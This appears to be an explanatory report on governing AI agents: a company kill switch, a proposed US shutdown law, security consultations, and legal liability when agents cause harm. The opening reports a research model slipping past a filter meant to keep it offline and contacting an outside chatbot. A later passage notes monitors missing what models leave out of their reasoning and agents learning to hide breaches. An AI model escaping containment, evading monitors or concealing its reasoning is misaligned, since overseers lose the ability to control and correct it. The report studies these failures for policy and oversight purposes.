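A company that runs thousands of agents needs a way to stop them centrally, and OpenAI learned in September 2026 that its own was unreliable. One of its research models found a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot.

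In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* introduced a central system of the same name that tracks the jobs running models across the company's research computers. The Chinese news site Ifeng explains the mechanism in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model being trained and send Control Room the ID number of any job that should stop. A job needs new permission each time it requests more output from its model, and Control Room refuses any job on the stop list. The refusal can take up to 35 seconds because the system temporarily stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, all requests are refused by default.

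The 35 seconds start when a person or a monitor decides to intervene. In the September incident, a working Control Room would have cut the last two and a half hours to about half a minute, but it would not have shortened the 18 minutes before that. An agent can also submit a form or send an email in much less than 35 seconds. Control Room depends on detection, and a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may miss whatever the model leaves out of it.

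Refusing by default would not suit a shoe return. When a research job stops without warning, OpenAI mostly loses time and computing power. In a public product, the same rule would leave many customers with half-finished tasks whenever the control system broke down. Control Room covers OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, and the company says it has separate arrangements for shutting down its public services.

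### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the US Congress would require the largest AI products to have a shutdown capability. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. At the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

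The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer others a system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to be able to stop a model's output, cut off users and shut the system down. The companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the department could order a shutdown or a milder step, and a company that defied the order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. An appeal would not suspend the order.

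Because a shutdown can do damage, the department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules. It would also have to consider a graduated scheme in which a company could first slow a system down, disable one of its abilities, or move operations to a backup or an earlier version. For the shoe-return agent, switching to an earlier version that finishes open returns but accepts no new ones would be better than a sudden stop.

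Harm counts as an incident only if unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. But the definition sets no minimum harm when a system hides an action from a monitor or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, it could therefore cover quite trivial behaviour, although any order would have to be proportionate.

The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and companies that do not offer the system to others. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The September escape also happened inside OpenAI's research operation. The bill would regulate public products but leave research systems like those under Control Room largely to the companies. Rep. Ted Lieu has also said that the current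 text would not affect open-weight models, according to his office. Developers cannot shut these models down centrally because anyone can download and run them.

### What NIST's consultation found

In the spring, NIST staff summarised the comments the agency's request had drawn on how to secure agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for AI Agents*, report that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these hold back adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They saw a role for government in giving practical guidance, helping organisations share information and promoting standards.

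The CSET report takes much of its security list from ordinary software practice, including the long-established principle of limiting permissions to what a task requires. These practices need adapting for agents because an attacker can take control of an agent that reads email with an ordinary sentence in a message, without exploiting a flaw in the program code. The consensus on safeguards is too general to settle which ones deserve priority.

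The CSET workshop concentrated on the system and ecosystem layers, whereas NIST also asked about controls on the model, such as training it to resist hidden instructions. NIST asked about limits on tools and human approval of important actions as well. For the ecosystem layer, it asked how to restrict where agents act and how to manage their interactions with websites and other agents.

Hijacking is a good reason to include model-level measures, since the attack exploits how models read text. But the workshop's reservation about such measures applies here too. Training can reduce how often hostile emails succeed, but an agent without permission to change the refund account cannot change it, however convincing the email is.

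### What the safeguards cost and who should hold control

Toner and colleagues warn that security measures can reduce performance. Training a model to resist attacks may make it worse at other tasks, and data minimisation removes information the model could use to adapt to its user. Monitoring also takes computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

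Human review takes time. If the shoe-return agent asks for approval at each of twenty steps, and each check takes 30 seconds, the user spends ten minutes on a return that might take no longer by hand. If the agent asks only before submitting the form and before booking the courier, the checks take one minute. This approach depends on choosing the right two steps, and a user who sees fewer steps may miss a harmful sequence. OpenAI made the first version of its session monitor deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less often.

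The CSET report treats how to build controls and who should use them as separate questions, and does not settle the second. The 2026 measures give control to different parties. OpenAI's session monitor lets the user decide whether a paused agent may continue, while Control Room leaves that decision to the company. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government could order the company to stop. The user seems the natural person to control an agent that is returning shoes, but not if the user sent it to claim refunds for shoes that nobody bought.

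## Who is legally responsible when an agent causes harm

Toner and colleagues start from the premise that most existing law applies to AI agents. They cite the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, which has stated that there is "no AI exemption" to existing laws. Companies that use agents in health care or finance must also follow the rules of those sectors. It is less clear how courts should apply legal doctrines made for people when software acts by itself.

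In 2026 the FTC used its existing powers to investigate AI developers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer. In subpoenas of 14 October, each more than 50 pages long, it asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

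The FTC can act against practices that are unfair or deceptive to consumers. A company that advertises an agent as safe while hiding serious failures could fall under that rule. An unreleased model that breaks into another company's servers fits less easily, because it has no customers to deceive. The inquiries have not established that either company broke the law. A victim who wants compensation must usually rely instead on contract law or tort law, which covers civil wrongs outside contracts.

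### Claims over deleted files

Suppose a furniture firm tells its agent to tidy a folder the firm shares with a supplier. The agent mistakes the supplier's design drawings for old duplicates and deletes them, and redrawing them costs $40,000. The firm bought the agent from an app maker, which built it on another company's language model. If the firm's contract with the supplier requires it to keep files safe, the supplier can sue for breach. Otherwise the supplier has to rely on tort law. The table applies the liability standards in the CSET report to this case under US law.

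| Route | Main defendant | What the supplier must prove | Where the claim may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence (reasonable care) | The firm or the app maker | A duty of care, careless conduct and a resulting loss | Nobody could foresee the deletion |
| Negligence (professional care) | The app maker | Conduct below the standard of its profession | Courts have rarely treated software development as such a profession |
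| Strict liability | The firm | An abnormally dangerous activity that caused the loss | Tidying a folder is nothing like using explosives |
| Product liability | The app maker, perhaps the model maker | A defect at the time of sale that caused the loss | The court may not count software as a product, or lost data as property damage |
| Vicarious liability | The firm | A wrong that the agent committed while doing its job | The law does not recognise software as a legal agent |

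Negligence is the most common standard, and a mistake by the agent is not enough to prove negligence. Herbosch notes in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that AI decisions are as fallible as human ones, so wider use will inevitably cause some harm. The supplier has to identify a precaution that a careful company would have taken. US courts sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost is lower than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. If the agent wrongly deletes an outsider's files once in 2,000 jobs, the expected loss is $20 per job, and a firm that saves $2 per job by not having an employee confirm deletions is negligent. If the error happens once in 100,000 jobs, the expected loss is 40 cents and the firm can defend its choice. In practice, the two sides may not know the error rate, and the supplier may need the agent's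 activity log to prove what happened.

Under the reasonable care standard, a jury decides what precautions were appropriate. For doctors and lawyers, the profession sets the standard and the jury decides whether the defendant met it. Toner and colleagues point out that AI companies might face more liability if courts apply reasonable care instead of a professional standard.

Under California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not claim that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. According to the legislation database AGORA, defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and may present evidence that others were partly at fault. A firm that calls the deletion unforeseeable comes close to the forbidden defence, but the supplier's failure to keep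 a backup could still count against the supplier. AB 316 answers only part of the report's question about who should be liable, because it does not decide which of the companies behind an AI should pay.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier to prove. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Each EU country's law therefore still determines how negligence applies to AI, a question the report raises.

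Product liability depends on the type of defect. Courts apply something like strict liability to manufacturing defects but judge defects in design or warnings more like negligence. The supplier would probably allege a design defect, because the app maker could have made the agent move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them. US courts have generally not held software companies liable under product liability law for harm to users.

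The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles that question for Europe by treating software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Claimants can sue the maker of a defective component, such as the language model, as well as the maker of the finished product. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove, a court can presume one when the claimant shows it is likely. The directive compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so it would help a person whose family photographs the agent had deleted, but not the furniture supplier.

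Vicarious liability would suit the supplier best because the supplier would not have to prove that the firm was careless. If a human employee had negligently deleted the drawings at work, the firm would owe compensation even if it had trained and supervised that employee well. "Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World" records disagreement among its authors about whether the same reasoning should apply to software.

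### The dispute over agency law

Vicarious liability belongs partly to agency law, which covers one party (the agent) acting on behalf of another (the principal). The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US common law, requires the agent to consent to this role. It also states that a computer program cannot be an agent and is "at present" an instrument of the person who uses it. Noam Kolt, who co-wrote the CSET report, observes in *Governing AI Agents* (2026) that "at present" allows for a different rule, and that the *Restatement* cites only one article in support of its current position.

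In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Anat Lior, another co-author, compares the agency analogy with others that scholars have proposed for AI, including products, animals and "electronic persons". Lior considers agency the best fit because it leads naturally to the rule that employers answer for their employees. Under that rule, victims would get a remedy and the industry could keep developing.

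Samir Chopra and Laurence White had made a similar case in their book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They suggested that courts could treat AI systems as "constructive" agents, applying agency rules even though the formal requirements are not met. Kolt draws on their work for a possible compromise, in which the argument for applying agency law strengthens as a system becomes more autonomous.

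Kolt uses agency law to analyse the problems of AI agents, such as an agent that knows more than its principal or exceeds its authority, but does not argue that courts should apply it directly. He also doubts that the usual remedies will work. Employers' bonuses and threats of dismissal would not motivate an AI agent, which has no wages to lose. Giving it an interest in money would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. The agent in the example also lacked competence, not motivation, since it misjudged which files were duplicates. Supervision is also difficult when an agent works faster than people can follow.

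These objections are weaker against vicarious liability than against agency law as a whole. Making the furniture firm pay gives it a reason to restrict what its agent can delete, even if the agent itself doesn't care about money.

Kolt worries that a firm might escape liability by leaving its AI unsupervised, because a principal's responsibility often depends on how much control it has over the agent. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who calls this a perverse incentive. The risk depends largely on whether courts look at the control a firm exercises or the control it has a right to exercise. Employers are liable for employees they rarely watch because they have the right to direct the work. Courts could treat a firm's right to configure its AI agent in the same way.

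As an alternative, Kolt proposes assigning liability based on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The furniture firm could have withheld permission to delete files, and the app maker could have added a recycle bin. It is unclear who would be liable under this test if the firm had more control but the app maker has more money. Kolt also sees a useful model in the rule that principals are liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. A comparable rule for AI could cover developers as well as users.

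### Agents designed to obey the law

Cullen O'Keefe and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who also co-wrote the CSET report, later proposed building legal limits into the agent itself. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), they and their colleagues argue that agents in high-stakes settings should refuse illegal orders from their principals. Earlier proposals of this kind assumed that programmers would have to translate laws into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts. They also propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents.

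The proposal complements vicarious liability, and its proponents consider it most useful where the threat of a lawsuit is weak. Their main example is government, because immunity rules often protect officials and the state from claims. In the furniture case, a law-following agent should refuse an order to destroy the supplier's drawings as revenge in a payment dispute. It could still delete them by mistake, but a legal duty on the agent might help the supplier even then. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by the agent, and a duty would give the court a standard for finding one.

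*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the legal basis and technical feasibility of law-following AI. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning is a reason for caution about feasibility, because an agent may learn to stop mentioning a breach instead of avoiding it. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim a consensus among them.

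### An agent's state of mind

Many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or intended. Suppose the furniture firm's agent had identified whose drawings they were and deleted them anyway to save storage space. A human employee who did this would have knowingly destroyed another company's work, which could justify a more serious claim than negligence. But if a court decides that software cannot know anything, and nobody at the firm knew of the deletion, that claim may fail.

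Toner and colleagues warn that treating AI systems as having no state of mind could shield their users and developers from vicarious liability. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, raise the same concern about any liability rule that depends on intention. They would judge AI by objective standards, which compare its conduct with that of a careful actor. Ordinary negligence law already largely does this, so the problem mainly affects claims that require intent or knowledge.

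Courts could also attribute a state of mind to the agent. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that courts infer or impute intent to assign blame and manage risk, and that legal intent has never simply described what happens in someone's mind. It adds that existing doctrines already let courts attribute an AI's conduct to a human principal. Companies are a precedent. In 1853 a Connecticut court accepted that a bank could be liable for a malicious lawsuit, although a bank has no mind of its own. The analogy is imperfect because a bank's decisions usually come from people whose motives a court can examine. For an AI agent, a court would have to rely on the agent's instructions, actions and perhaps written reasoning.

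### Legal personhood

Several workshop participants stressed that legal personhood is a status the law creates for a purpose. A company can own property and appear in court without being the equal of a human, and legislators could give AI agents an even narrower set of rights and duties. Personhood alone would not help the furniture supplier, since a claim against an agent with no money is worthless. Legislators could require each agent to have assets or insurance. But if they also made the agent solely liable, the firm could limit its losses by giving the agent as little money as the law allowed.

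Air Canada tried to avoid liability in a similar way without any such law. Its chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that customers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. When the passenger sued, the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It rejected the argument and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

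The decision predates the CSET workshop and binds no other court. It clearly answers part of the personhood question, in that a company cannot turn its chatbot into a separate defendant merely by saying so. The tribunal held the airline responsible for its own website, so it did not need to decide whether software can be a legal agent.

### Who counts as the principal

Even if courts accept the agency analogy, they must decide who the agent was acting for. Toner and colleagues doubt the obvious answer, the user, when an agent does something very different from what its user wanted. In the furniture case, the firm wanted a tidy folder, but the app maker may have set the agent to delete old files to save money on storage, and the model maker may have trained the model to finish tasks without asking questions. Workshop participants suggested recognising several principals, but the court would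 still have to decide whose wishes caused the deletion.

Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call developers, platforms and advertisers "shadow principals" when an agent also serves their interests, which the user may not know about. Lee, in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, concludes that agency law currently lacks the tools to deal with shadow principals.

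The US case *Mobley v. Workday* shows how a supplier of AI can be liable alongside its customers. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, who had applied for more than 100 jobs through its system, accused the company of discrimination. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated the task of rejecting candidates to it. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age discrimination claims to go forward as a collective action.

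In this case the legal agent is the company, not its software. The rulings were preliminary and did not decide whether the software discriminated. They partly answer the report's question about who can be held liable, because a customer's decision to use an AI does not automatically protect the company that sold it. But they rest on employment discrimination law, so the furniture supplier could not simply apply them to lost files.

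### Industry standards

In a negligence case, a jury often compares the defendant with the rest of its industry. If most app makers promised to make deletions reversible, the furniture supplier could use that promise as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Toner and colleagues therefore expect some indirect legal force from voluntary promises, including those that AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 and at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Ruberry (2026) reports in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that technology leaders signed another self-regulatory accord at the White House in late September 2026.

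The comparison can also protect a careless company if the whole industry does little. Fewer than 20% of developers in the first edition of the AI Agent Index disclosed a formal safety policy (Kolt 2025, *Challenges in Governing AI Agents*). A defendant could cite this figure as evidence that it did no worse than others. However, common practice does not settle the matter in US law. In 1932, an appeals court held tug owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although such radios were not yet standard on tugs.

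Voluntary standards may also lead a company's lawyers to prefer vague promises, because if the company publishes a detailed safety policy and then breaks it, the policy is good evidence against it in court.

### Insurance and the limits of tort law

Toner and colleagues use the example of credit cards to argue that liability can encourage innovation, though developers often fear it will slow it. When card providers became liable for fraud, they developed better security, and fraud fell. Liability could similarly encourage app makers to invest in making deletions reversible. But card providers could see the transactions and count the losses, while the maker of a language model may never learn that an agent built on it has deleted someone's drawings.

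Insurance can turn a rare, ruinous loss into a regular cost. It also gives the insurer a reason to measure the risk and the customer a reason to reduce it. If 1,000 firms each face a 1% chance per year of a $40,000 claim, the expected cost is $400 per firm, and an insurer could offer a discount to firms whose agents cannot delete files permanently. This calculation depends on an accurate estimate of the chance of a claim. Insurers usually base that estimate on past claims, which are a poor guide when developers replace the underlying models every few months.

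Tort law has limits that insurance does not remove. It mostly applies after harm has occurred, although the prospect of paying damages can deter carelessness. It works better for physical injuries than for emotional harm or purely financial losses, and many of the losses that office agents cause are financial. Many victims also cannot afford to sue, and others lose too little to justify it. If an agent destroys $50 worth of work at each of 20,000 businesses, the total damage is $1 million, but no single business has a reason to hire a lawyer. A class action can sometimes combine such claims if the victims find out that the same agent was responsible.
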